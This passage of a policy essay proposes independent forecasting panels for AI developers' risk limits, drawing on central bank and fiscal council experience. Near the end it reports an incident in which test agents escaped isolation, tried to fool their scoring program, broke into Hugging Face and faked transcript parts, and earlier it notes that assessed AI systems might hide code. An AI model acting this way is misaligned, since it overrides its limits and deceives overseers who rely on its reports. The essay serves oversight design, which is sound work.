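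Career concerns may also distort forecasts. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, found a regional bias in the bank presidents' forecasts from 1992 to 2004, which was stronger among non-voters and in the year before a president came up for election. A panel that forecasts AI risks would be safer with single fixed terms, so that no member would worry about reappointment while judging a major release.

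Some forecasters bias their forecasts in one direction because they consider errors in the other direction worse. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2021), in *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*, studied five central banks' forecasts of their own interest rates. The banks behaved as if forecasting too high a long-term path was twice as bad as forecasting too low by the same amount. If errors are worse in proportion to their size, a forecaster with those preferences should publish a number that she expects the outcome to exceed two times out of three.

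A panel might instead overstate the risk, because its members would face terrible publicity if they gave a low forecast before a disaster and hardly any if they delayed a harmless product. They might answer 4% when they believed 2%. A developer should ask for the panel's actual probability and put any extra caution into the limit, where everyone can see it.

### Finance ministries near a limit

Finance ministries are a clearer cautionary example, because a favourable forecast benefits them immediately. A government that predicts fast growth can also predict high tax revenue and a small deficit, and so put off unpopular cuts. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments' forecasts of the budget balance were too favourable by 0.2% of GDP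 one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The forecasts were more optimistic during booms.

Euro area countries had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were even more biased. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Schreger found that governments were especially optimistic if their deficits were already above 3% when they made the forecast. These governments predicted rapid improvements that did not happen.

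Finance ministries can be tempted to overstate growth because a higher growth forecast lowers the forecast deficit. Suppose a country has a deficit of 4% of GDP, and each extra point of growth would reduce it by half a point. The finance ministry can bring the forecast deficit down to 3% by adding two points to its growth forecast, without raising a tax or cutting a programme.

Bad luck accounts for some of the average error, since almost no budget forecasts allowed for the 2008 crisis. Some ministers may also have sincerely planned cuts that they later failed to get through parliament. But bad luck alone doesn't explain why governments above the limit were especially optimistic.

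A developer with a risk limit would be in a similar position to these governments. It would gain from forecasting risk below that limit, and it would suffer the consequences of a bad forecast only later, if at all. The central banks' bias of a few tenths of a point is probably a poor guide to how strongly a developer would be tempted to distort its forecast.

### Ways to bend a forecast without lying

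An inflation forecast can assume a constant interest rate, the path markets expect, or the central bank's own expected path. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, compared all three assumptions at the Bank of England and the first two at Brazil's central bank. In theory, the bank's own expected path should give the most accurate forecasts and a constant rate the least accurate, but they found hardly any significant differences in accuracy.

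That is reassuring about accuracy but worrying for a forecast-based commitment, because an institution could choose whichever assumption kept its forecast within the limit, and people might never detect this from its record of accuracy.

The assumption behind a forecast can also differ from what the institution has just decided. Codera's post *SARB policy communication and forecast bias* points out that South Africa's central bank had raised its rate to 7% but published forecasts based on a rate of 6.3% at the end of the year. The forecasts therefore assumed a looser policy than the one in force.

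The choice of date for a forecast's assumptions can have a similar effect. Goodhart understood that the Bank of England's forecasts used the interest-rate path that markets had expected before its latest decision. If the decision surprised the markets, the forecast was out of date when the Bank published it.

In Sweden, whether the central bank appeared to be on course depended on which price index a reader checked. Its official target was for the consumer price index, which includes mortgage interest, but it also forecast a version that holds mortgage rates fixed. Its three-year forecasts were 0.06 points from target on that version and 0.91 points away on the official index. Tura-Gawron concludes that the bank was effectively targeting the second measure. The bank had a good reason to prefer it, because higher interest rates increase mortgage costs and so push up the official index at first.

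Each of these choices has a counterpart at an AI developer. In the running example, the limit is 2%, and an honest forecast is 5% without new safeguards and 1.5% with a working monitor.

| Choice | Convenient version | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The panel must assume that an unfinished monitor will be ready on release day | 1.5%, although a 30% chance of having no monitor would make it about 2.6% |
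| Horizon | Four months instead of twelve | 1.7% instead of 5%, if the risk is steady |
| Model | The panel must start from the record of older, weaker agents | 2% instead of 5%, if the older agents broke in that often |
| Date | The panel reports a week before the final security tests | Leaves out whatever the tests find |
| Wording | Only break-ins that the victim confirms within the year count | 2% instead of 5%, if victims confirm 40% of them |
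| Access to evidence | The panel gets a summary of the tests two days before its deadline | Leaves out whatever the summary omits |

Many of these choices are defensible. Requiring the victim's confirmation makes disputes easier to settle, and no company can finish all its testing before it starts planning a release. The danger is in letting the developer choose after it has some idea of what forecast each version would produce. The developer could also combine several small changes. A six-month horizon cuts a 5% forecast to about 2.5%, and a definition that excludes one break-in in four then brings it below 2%.

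Promised safeguards are the hardest of these to police, because they resemble the budget cuts that governments planned and didn't make. The panel can forecast the release as if the developer shipped it that day, and count a safeguard only after seeing it work.

The AI systems under assessment might themselves mislead forecasters, for instance by hiding code, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this.

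### Which remedies have worked

Fixed wording would stop a developer from redefining a break-in after seeing the forecast, but the euro area's experience suggests that this isn't enough. The euro area's deficit limit was fixed at 3% of GDP, and governments kept their projected deficits under it by forecasting optimistically.

Vague wording is worse, though, because it makes distortion hard to prove. Until 2021, the ECB described its inflation target only as below, but close to, 2%. Granziera and colleagues had to choose a figure for the target before they could test whether the ECB's forecasts leaned towards it. Their evidence is stronger if the target was 1.7% and is not statistically significant if it was 1.9%. A developer could avoid any such test by setting its limit at "a low probability".

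Publishing the assumptions has helped outsiders catch problems. Codera could object to the South African forecasts because the 6.3% assumption was public. For years, the Bank of England published forecasts under both a constant interest rate and the market's expected path, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. A developer could publish one forecast with the unfinished monitor and one without it. If the two fell on opposite sides of the limit, readers would know that the release depended on finishing the monitor.

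Openness can make forecasters reluctant to change their minds. *Reputation and Forecast Revisions* (Tillmann, 2011) found that between 1992 and 2000, FOMC members changed their forecasts too much at the first revision and too little at the last, as people might if they wanted to protect their reputations. The tendency to revise too little at the end grew stronger after the committee became more open in 1994. Market Monetarist's blog post *Yet another argument for prediction markets* takes this as a reason to prefer markets, though a market on AI break-ins would suffer from thin trading and manipulation. A panel could instead keep each member's forecast anonymous until the question resolves.

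Using several forecasters limits the influence of any one who exaggerates. Rülke and Tillmann cite research in which adjusting for outliers made the FOMC's inflation forecasts more accurate. But several forecasters can share a mistake. In 2020, the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve all forecast inflation of about 2% or less for 2022, and it exceeded 5% in all three economies. Goodhart and Pradhan describe central banks, financial markets and academic economists as an "echo chamber". A second panel would add little if its members had the same training and read the same summary from the developer.

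Charemza and Ladley's comparison suggests a better use for a second panel. The developer could give it the same evidence and question, without telling it the limit or using its answer to make the decision. If the official panel kept answering 1.8% or 1.9% where the second panel answered 3%, outsiders would have grounds for suspicion long before there had been enough break-ins to show which panel was more accurate. Forecasts bunched just below 2% would not be sufficient grounds by themselves, since an honest developer would also add safeguards until its forecast fell below the limit and then stop.

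The best-supported remedy is to have the forecast made by someone who doesn't benefit from it. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro-area countries where an independent fiscal institution supplied budget forecasts, and Frankel found no general over-optimism in Chile, where outside panels supply key assumptions. These are comparisons between countries, and a government willing to give up control of its forecasts may have been more honest to begin with.

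Penalties for concealment are the least tested remedy for AI forecasts. Abaluck proposes large fines, suspension or loss of permission to train and release frontier models, and criminal liability for wilful concealment that seriously impairs oversight, with heavier penalties if the concealment foreseeably put the public at catastrophic risk. Goodhart and Pradhan think that fear of a leak was enough to keep central banks honest, but far more people see a central bank's forecast than might see a developer's unreleased test results. Abaluck would also require regular audits of whether the evaluators had received complete records. Because a regulator can punish only the concealment it finds, these audits probably matter more than the size of the fines.

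## What happened when governments bound themselves to independent forecasts

Central banks mostly target their own forecasts, so finance ministries are a better test of whether an institution will act on a number it doesn't control. In Chile, panels of outside experts supply two numbers that help determine how much the government may spend. In Britain, an independent office forecasts whether the government will meet its own budget rules. An AI developer with a forecast-based commitment would be in much the same position as these governments.

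### Chile's copper price

Chile's government earns a lot of money from copper, and the price of copper swings widely. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel (2011) writes that governments in countries that depend on a commodity usually spend too much during a boom and have to make cuts in the next recession. Real copper prices tend to return to their average in the long run, but people don't readily see this while prices are high.

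Since 2000, Chile has had a rule meant to prevent this. The government sets a target for its structural balance, which is what its budget balance would be if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy produced its normal amount. One panel estimates the average copper price over the next ten years, and another estimates the economy's trend growth. The finance ministry uses both numbers to calculate structural revenue, and the government may then spend

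$$G = R(p^*, y^*) - B$$

where $R$ is structural revenue, $p^*$ is the panel's copper price, $y^*$ is trend output and $B$ is the target balance, which is negative if the government plans a deficit.

In September 2026, the experts set the copper price for the 2027 budget at $5.37 a pound, up from $4.38 the year before, and trend growth outside mining at 2.6%, according to El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026). Experts cited in Alonso's *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz* (2026) estimated that the higher copper price would add about $2 billion to structural revenue.

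Suppose that structural revenue was $80 billion at the old price and that the target allows a deficit of $8 billion. The government could have spent $88 billion. At the new price, structural revenue is $82 billion and the government can spend $90 billion. What copper actually sells for that year makes no difference to this limit:

| Actual copper price | Actual revenue | Permitted spending | Actual deficit |
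|---|---|---|---|
| $6.37 | $84 billion | $90 billion | $6 billion |
| $5.37 | $82 billion | $90 billion | $8 billion |
| $4.37 | $80 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |

The government has to save the extra money in a good year and may borrow more in a bad one. A minister can't increase spending by predicting a higher copper price, because the panel makes that prediction.

Frankel thinks the panels mattered more than the rule, since other countries with formal budget rules still produced over-optimistic forecasts. The case for the panels rests mainly on this comparison with other countries. Comparing Chile's own forecasts before and after the panels took over is less informative, because copper became so much more expensive during the 2000s that almost any forecast from the early years would look cautious.

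### Strains on the Chilean rule

Chile's panels supply only two numbers. The government still chooses the target, forecasts actual growth and decides what to do if it is going to miss.

In August 2026, a separate watchdog, the Autonomous Fiscal Council, warned that the extra revenue from high copper prices would be temporary and that in 2029 public debt would pass the level it considers prudent. The council also worried that the plan to reduce the deficit relied heavily on the extra growth projected from a reconstruction law (Valdenegro, *Consejo Fiscal enfría el entusiasmo por el alza histórica del cobre*, 2026). Most of the economists interviewed for Alonso's *Expertos se suman al CFA* (2026) saw a risk that the government would miss its 2026 structural deficit target of 2.6% of GDP.

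The finance ministry disagreed, and in October it projected a structural deficit of only 2.3%, according to Alonso's *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta* (2026), and expected economic growth to rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 3.3% in 2027. Three weeks later, the council estimated a more than 50% chance that debt would exceed the prudent level within three years. Cooperativa's *CFA* (2026) also quotes the council's warning that structural revenue would not be enough to pay for medium-term spending and meet the targets.

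This is very close to the forecast an AI commitment needs, since an independent body gave the probability of crossing a stated limit. But the council only advises. Its vice-president, Sebastián Izquierdo, said in *Vicepresidente del CFA* (Alonso, 2026) that giving the ministry unwelcome news was part of the council's mandate, and that meeting the current targets mattered for the rule's credibility. The copper panel has more power over the budget than the council, although it answers a much narrower question.

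The panel may also have been too optimistic, as independent experts can be during a boom. Less than three weeks after the council called the copper revenue temporary, the panel raised its ten-year price by 23%, which allowed the government to treat some of that revenue as lasting. The council and the panel could both be right, because the price could fall a long way from its peak and still average $5.37.

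An AI developer could copy Chile by having outsiders make only the estimate that its own staff are most likely to get wrong, and calculating the rest of the risk itself. For break-ins by agents, that estimate is probably the chance that an attempt gets past the developer's new controls. This would be easier to set up than a full forecasting panel, but the developer could then be too optimistic about how often its agents attempt a break-in, much as a Chilean government can be too optimistic about growth.

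### Britain's thin margins

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. The law requires it to assess at least once a financial year whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal mandate, which the government writes itself. The present mandate requires the current budget, roughly revenue minus day-to-day spending, to be in surplus in 2029-30.

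The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, describes this year's process. The OBR first forecast the economy and the budget without any new policies, and sent the result to the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, on 18 September. A week later, the Treasury sent back draft tax and spending measures. The OBR returned a forecast that included them on 2 October, and the Treasury made its final decisions on 20 October. The chancellor could therefore adjust the plan in response to the forecast, as an AI developer would by submitting several release plans to a panel.

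The final forecast showed a surplus of £15 billion in 2029-30, so the government was on course to meet its mandate. However, the OBR put the chance of meeting it at 56%, and calculated how much larger the forecast surplus would have to be to raise that chance.

| Forecast surplus in 2029-30 | Chance of meeting the mandate |
|---|---|
| £15 billion | 56% |
| £25 billion | 60% |
| £50 billion | 70% |

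A British government meets its budget rule if the Office for Budget Responsibility's central forecast shows a surplus, so it needs only about a 50% chance of success. An AI developer held to the same standard would be promising that a disaster is less likely than not. If budget forecast errors followed a normal distribution, a 98% chance of success would require a forecast surplus of about £200 billion, or 5% to 6% of GDP, which no chancellor would plan for. A strict limit on AI risk could be similarly expensive if the developer has no cheap safeguards left to add.

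Chancellors since 2010 have left themselves an average margin of nearly £30 billion, while the OBR's forecasts three years ahead have typically been off by £34 billion. Before the 2025 Budget, the research institute IFS estimated that if the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, again left a margin of £10 billion, she would have a two-in-three chance of still meeting her borrowing rule the following spring without new tax rises or spending cuts. Her chance of getting through three years of forecasts without them would be one in five. In the Budget she left £22 billion, and within a year it had shrunk to £15 billion, mostly because of higher interest costs.

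A chancellor who wants a bigger margin has to raise taxes or cut spending now, and a successor may get most of the benefit. A developer would be under similar pressure to release a model with a forecast of 1.9% when its limit is 2%. If the forecast then rose slightly, the developer would have to restrict a product that customers already relied on. It could avoid this by requiring a forecast of 1% or less for a new release and restricting existing models only if their forecast rose above 2%.

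The British rule shares a weakness that Woodford identified in central banks that always promise to reach their target in two years. In October 2024 and March 2025, the OBR forecast that the current budget would move into surplus in 2027-28. It moved the date to 2028-29 in November 2025 and to 2029-30 in October 2026. The government was on course to meet its mandate every time. Sharp rises in energy prices and interest rates in 2026 explain part of the delay, but the OBR also blames governments' decisions to put off cutting the deficit. From now on the target year will move forward with the forecast, so the government can stay on course to meet its mandate even if the surplus is always three years away.

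### Fuel duty and the limits of independence

The OBR makes its own judgements about the economy, but the law requires its forecasts to reflect the government's current policy, however doubtful that policy looks.

The best example is fuel duty, a tax on petrol and diesel. The stated policy is to raise it every year in line with inflation. Governments have repeatedly frozen it instead, and in 2022 they introduced a "temporary" cut of 5p a litre. The October 2026 Budget extended the freeze and the cut until July 2027. The OBR calculates that the freezes and the cut will have cost £139 billion by 2027-28, compared with the stated policy. Yet its forecast for 2029-30 still has to include the planned increases. Without them, the forecast surplus would be about £10 billion instead of £14.5 billion.

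The same law keeps some likely costs out of the forecast. The government has said it intends to create a National Care Service, but it hasn't settled the design. The OBR cites an earlier estimate that social care reform could cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year, and the upper figure would use up the whole margin. The forecast includes none of this cost because the plan is not yet firm policy.

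The law makes sense because forecasters who could ignore any policy they found implausible would be making political judgements, and ministers could fairly complain. The OBR's solution is to publish a second figure showing the margin if fuel duty stays frozen, but only the first, more favourable figure counts towards the mandate.

An AI panel would face this problem whenever a release plan relied on a safeguard the developer had previously promised but not delivered. The panel should be able to decide which of the two forecasts to compare with the limit. This would give it more power than the OBR has, but judging a developer's record of finishing its monitors on time is much less political than judging a government's tax policy.

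### What independence required

The recent troubles of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) show which protections matter for independent forecasters. Shortly before the 2025 Budget, the OBR revised its economic forecasts, and Chancellor Rachel Reeves complained to The Times that "they are choosing this moment to make those revisions". City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* also describes her plan to have the OBR publish only one fiscal forecast a year. The OBR still published a forecast in March 2026, but it did not formally assess whether the government was meeting its fiscal rules again until October.

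On Budget day in November 2025, people gained early access to the OBR's report because of what the OBR calls a technical misconfiguration on its website. Its chair, Richard Hughes, stepped down in December, months after being appointed to a second five-year term. *HMT launches search for next OBR chair* (Markson, 2026) reports that the Treasury began looking for a successor on 20 February 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee approved the economist Jonathan Haskel for the post in July, when the OBR had been without a permanent chair for more than seven months.

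The OBR kept producing forecasts throughout, largely because a law required it to. A chancellor who dislikes an assessment can't cancel it, but she can overrule it. In an April 2026 statement carried by Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, a parliamentary committee described the OBR as a referee of the government's self-imposed rules and noted that the government was free to disagree with its assessment. The government can also change the rules, and Professional Adviser's *OBR independence 'a major advantage' for UK economy* mentions speculation in May 2026 that it wanted to. A developer's commitment would be even weaker if its own board could vote to dismiss the panel or change the limit.

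Funding is a weak point in the British design. In the Resolution Foundation's *The OBR*, a submission to Parliament in February 2026, Curtice, Smith and Stone recommend giving the OBR more resources and setting its budget separately from the Treasury's. A finance ministry that controls its forecaster's budget can, without threats, leave the office too short of staff to check the ministry's figures.

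The OBR has much better access to information. It relies on government departments for detailed tax and spending forecasts, but its staff question the officials who make them and can ask for changes. In October 2026, the OBR reported that it had received everything it requested and that nobody in government had pressed it to change its conclusions. It publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their advisers. It also disclosed that it couldn't certify the cost of one measure because the details changed after the deadline. An AI panel could likewise publish a log of its contacts with the developer and list any late changes to the release plan.

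The chancellor nominates the OBR's leaders and the Treasury Committee has to approve them, according to the government's *Chancellor announces Jonathan Haskel as preferred chair*. The committee found Haskel competent and independent, but complained that the Treasury had been slow to nominate him and then expected quick scrutiny. It warned that a future committee might ignore such requests for speed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026). Requiring a second party's approval is a weak check if the first party can leave it no time to refuse. Haskel's case also shows an advantage of keeping the chair's term separate from the chancellor's. Reeves nominated him, but he was assessing another chancellor's plans by his first Budget forecast.

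### Do fiscal councils work?

Fiscal councils, also called independent fiscal institutions, are outside bodies like the OBR that check a government's budget plans. The best evidence that they reduce bias comes from Frankel and Schreger, who found that budget forecasts were less optimistic in euro-area countries where those forecasts were independent.

Councils may also make lenders trust a government more. Curtice and colleagues cite academic studies that found councils reduced the interest governments paid. Applied to Britain's current debt, the studies' estimates imply a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

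That seems too high. Britain's net public debt is about £2.9 trillion, so the government would have to pay between 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points more in interest without a council. That is between a third and a half of what the central government spent on debt interest in 2025-26. As with the evidence on bias, countries that set up councils may have had more careful governments to begin with. The estimates are some evidence that lenders value an outside check, but they don't show how much it is worth.

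An honest forecast doesn't reduce a risk by itself, and fiscal councils haven't stopped governments from borrowing. British public debt rose from 38% of GDP in 2006 to 93% in 2026, and the OBR existed for most of that period. This doesn't show that the OBR failed, because its job is to forecast and assess, and debt might have risen faster without it.

### Who could forecast for an AI developer?

Several existing or planned bodies could do part of the job.

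| Candidate | Who pays | Who appoints | What it sees | Has it issued a probability of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Not specified in the policy | Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Nearly all of a Risk Report | The policy doesn't ask for one |
| METR | Companies have supplied access and model use | METR chooses its own staff, but needs each company's cooperation | Depends on the project | No regular forecast |
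| Auditors under the White House accord | The company being audited | The same company | The company's safety controls | The accord doesn't require one |
| Planned industry standards body | Probably its member companies | The founding companies are setting it up | Probably models before release | It hasn't started work |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Governments | Largely what companies share | No regular forecast |

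Anthropic's reviewers have the clearest rules. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Because of the word "entirely", a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify.

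Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It can divide a report among several of them, in which case there may be no reviewer who sees the whole report. They can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic writes the document they review and promises only to spend "some time" answering their questions. The OBR, by contrast, can commission new calculations from the departments it checks.

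METR has more experience working inside AI companies. It has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and investigated the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, which is directly relevant to the company's automated-research threshold. METR is less exposed to commercial pressure than a hired auditor, but it needs the companies' permission to see their systems, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse the next time. Its main assessments cover what models can do, how well monitoring works and what went wrong in past incidents. A panel could use all of these as evidence, but would still have to turn them into a probability.

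The auditors under the White House accord are the least independent of the five, because each company will hire its own. An auditor that gave one company a high forecast might struggle to win work from the other five companies. The companies could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

The planned standards body could run such a fund. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Its members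 pay for it, but it can fine or expel them, and it answers to a government regulator. Without a government regulator above the new body, the AI companies would have the final say over how it polices them.

Rubio-Licht also describes two ways of giving outsiders better access. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, backed by OpenAI, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the necessary expertise, but they would gain if a competitor had to delay its product, so their forecasts should carry much less weight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, and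 a duty to fix the problems testers find.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, don't depend on AI companies for money. But both sit inside larger government bodies that also want a strong AI industry, and neither has the OBR's separate legal status. A minister who had promised economic growth from AI might not welcome a forecast that stopped a major release.

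None of the bodies with access to the companies regularly publishes a probability of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such probabilities, but its forecasters don't see unreleased test results. A developer could combine access with forecasting by letting METR or a government institute examine its models and passing the evidence to a separate panel of forecasters. Several developers could fund the panel jointly. Its members could serve single fixed terms, and a body outside the industry could approve each appointment.

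As a much simpler start, Anthropic could ask its external reviewers to include in their published comments the probability of one specific harm occurring over the next twelve months. Anthropic chooses the reviewers for their knowledge of AI testing rather than their forecasting skill, so their first forecasts might not be very good, but outsiders could begin to track their accuracy.

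## Who is accountable when the forecast was on target and the outcome was not

Suppose an outside panel forecasts each year that the risk of a break-in by a developer's agents is 1.5%. The developer's limit is 2%, so it keeps releasing models, and there is a break-in every year for five years. If the true risk had been 1.5% a year, the chance of five break-ins in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so the forecasts were almost certainly wrong. But the developer only promised to keep the forecast at or below 2%, and it kept that promise every year.

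Judging developers by outcomes alone would also be unfair, because their outcomes, like those of central banks, depend on luck as well as care.

Luck should even out over time, so a long run of misses in the same direction, such as central banks have had, points to a problem with the forecasts.

### Years of misses in one direction

For much of the 2010s, the central banks of Sweden and the euro area forecast that inflation would rise back towards target, but it stayed too low. The Bank of England then underestimated inflation by much more.

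| Central bank | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riksbank, 2011–2016 | Inflation back at about 2% within three years | Below 2% every year, with mortgage rates held fixed |
| ECB, 2013–2019 | Inflation rising towards just under 2% | About 1% a year on average |
| Bank of England, November 2021 | A peak of around 5% in April 2022, and a little above 2% after two years | A peak of 11.1% in October 2022, and 3.9% after two years |

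If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of six in a row being too high is one in 64. The real chance is greater because one long slump can make several years' forecasts too high. Even so, after six such years the Riksbank had more reason to suspect its model than bad luck.

Between mid-2010 and mid-2011, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its interest rate from 0.25% to 2%. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor from 2007 to 2013, repeatedly voted for a lower rate, which he argued would bring inflation closer to target and reduce unemployment. He also objected that the majority's forecast assumed foreign interest rates would rise much faster than markets expected, which made a high Swedish rate look compatible with the inflation target. The majority was worried about household debt as well as inflation.

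Svensson left when his term ended, and in early 2015 the Riksbank cut its rate below zero to raise inflation. Economists still disagree about the debt, but his case on inflation was stronger than his opponents'. Outsiders could follow the dispute because the Riksbank published its minutes and named the dissenters. A panel forecasting AI risks could publish its dissenting forecasts too.

### The Bank of England's miss

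*Bank Rate maintained at 0.1%* (2021) reports that the Bank of England's rate-setting committee voted 7–2 in November 2021 to leave its interest rate at 0.1%, though it expected to raise the rate over the coming months. Inflation had been 3.1% in September. The committee was following the usual rule, since it forecast that inflation would be close to target in two years. That forecast assumed the interest rate would rise to about 1% by the end of 2022, and that wholesale energy prices would follow futures prices for six months and then stay flat.

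When inflation is more than a percentage point away from target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why. In the letter of 16 December, the Bank of England (2021) raised the expected peak in inflation to around 6%, largely because of gas and electricity prices. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. More letters followed, but the Bank only has to explain itself in them and describe what it is doing.

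In 2023, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its errors with those of other forecasters. His measure, the root mean squared error, is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. These are the figures for inflation one year ahead, in percentage points:

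| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Norges Bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank of England for its forecast errors. But those errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the private forecasters, as one would expect in the "echo chamber" that Goodhart and Pradhan describe. Comparing the two therefore shows only that the Bank was no worse than its peers.

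In the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff tried to separate bad luck from bad method by calculating what their models would have forecast given the shocks that came later. At its peak, inflation was more than eight percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021. Energy prices explained about half of that error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. But after 2022, the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and staff could not fully explain these errors by outside shocks.

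In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the rate-setting committee, defends the Bank against criticism made with hindsight. He says his students would object if he marked their homework with another week's answers. That is a fair defence when it comes to the invasion, but it doesn't apply to the years when the Bank kept making the same error.

He is more critical of forecasts from February 2025 to February 2026, when inflation tended to be lower than the Bank expected. The Bank's forecasts assumed the interest-rate path implied by markets, which he thinks was too high. On that path, inflation should have fallen below 2%, so a forecast that ended near the target implied that households and firms would spend more, which they did not do. The forecast was on target partly because of an assumption that few people would have defended on its own.

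### What changed and who paid

Bernanke found the most serious problems in the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff usually built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed.

He also describes errors that came from a forecast's conventions. In February 2021, the Bank had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to extend it, and shortly afterwards it did. Unemployment then came in lower than forecast. The fault lay with the convention, because the staff had followed their instructions and the extension was no surprise.

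Nobody clearly owned the forecast either. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes it as a mixture of staff projections and committee members' views that potentially nobody believed. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions from outside economists, list staff ownership of the forecast among the questions the review left open. The Bank has since moved partly toward staff ownership. Its published projections used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". They now start as a staff proposal, and a majority of the committee must agree they are a reasonable baseline.

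The Bank also now publishes regular evaluations of its forecast errors, along with the code, and it uses scenarios more, as Bernanke recommended. In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy prices, it published three scenarios and no central forecast. Former committee members interviewed for Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* support the approach. Taylor thinks scenarios are useful but can't replace a view of what is most likely to happen.

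Scenarios may be an honest way to describe an uncertain economy, but they make it harder to hold anyone to account. If a developer published forecasts of 0.5%, 2% and 6% for three scenarios without saying which one counted towards its limit, it could never break its promise.

New software does not help forecasters predict a war. The Bank of England brought back its central forecast in July, and it showed inflation at 2.6% a year later, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026). By November, energy prices had risen further. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast inflation of around 5% by mid-2027, and the committee raised its interest rate to 4%.

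The people responsible for the 2021 forecast faced few consequences. The press criticised them, and they answered questions in Parliament, where a House of Lords committee held an inquiry in 2023 and complained of too little diversity of thought at the Bank. No member of the rate-setting committee was dismissed over it. The consequences for the public were much worse. Someone with £10,000 in a current account in October 2021 could buy about 10% less with it a year later.

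This leniency can be defended, because a committee that expected to be sacked over an energy shock might raise interest rates far too high as a precaution, and good economists might refuse to join it. In the *Forecast Evaluation Report*, the Bank's chief economist argues that people should judge the committee on whether it sets good policy, with forecasts only as a means to that end. An AI developer with a forecast-based commitment couldn't use this argument so easily, because it promised specifically to keep the forecast below the limit.

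### The attack on Hugging Face

AI developers have no comparable record of forecasts, but a real break-in shows what one would have had to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

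On 8 July, OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the scoring program. On 11 July they began an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

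Like the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, this attack came from a test, so a promise about releases would not have prevented it. The promise would not have covered the unreleased model at all. It might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but a panel studying a plan for customers would have had little reason to consider thousands of agents in an internal hacking test.

The developer would have needed a forecast for the test itself. The question might have been, "If OpenAI runs these tests in this environment, what is the chance that an agent enters an outside organisation's systems within two weeks?" The panel would have had to answer before the tests started, because the attack came only three days after they began, and a forecast updated every few months would have been too slow.

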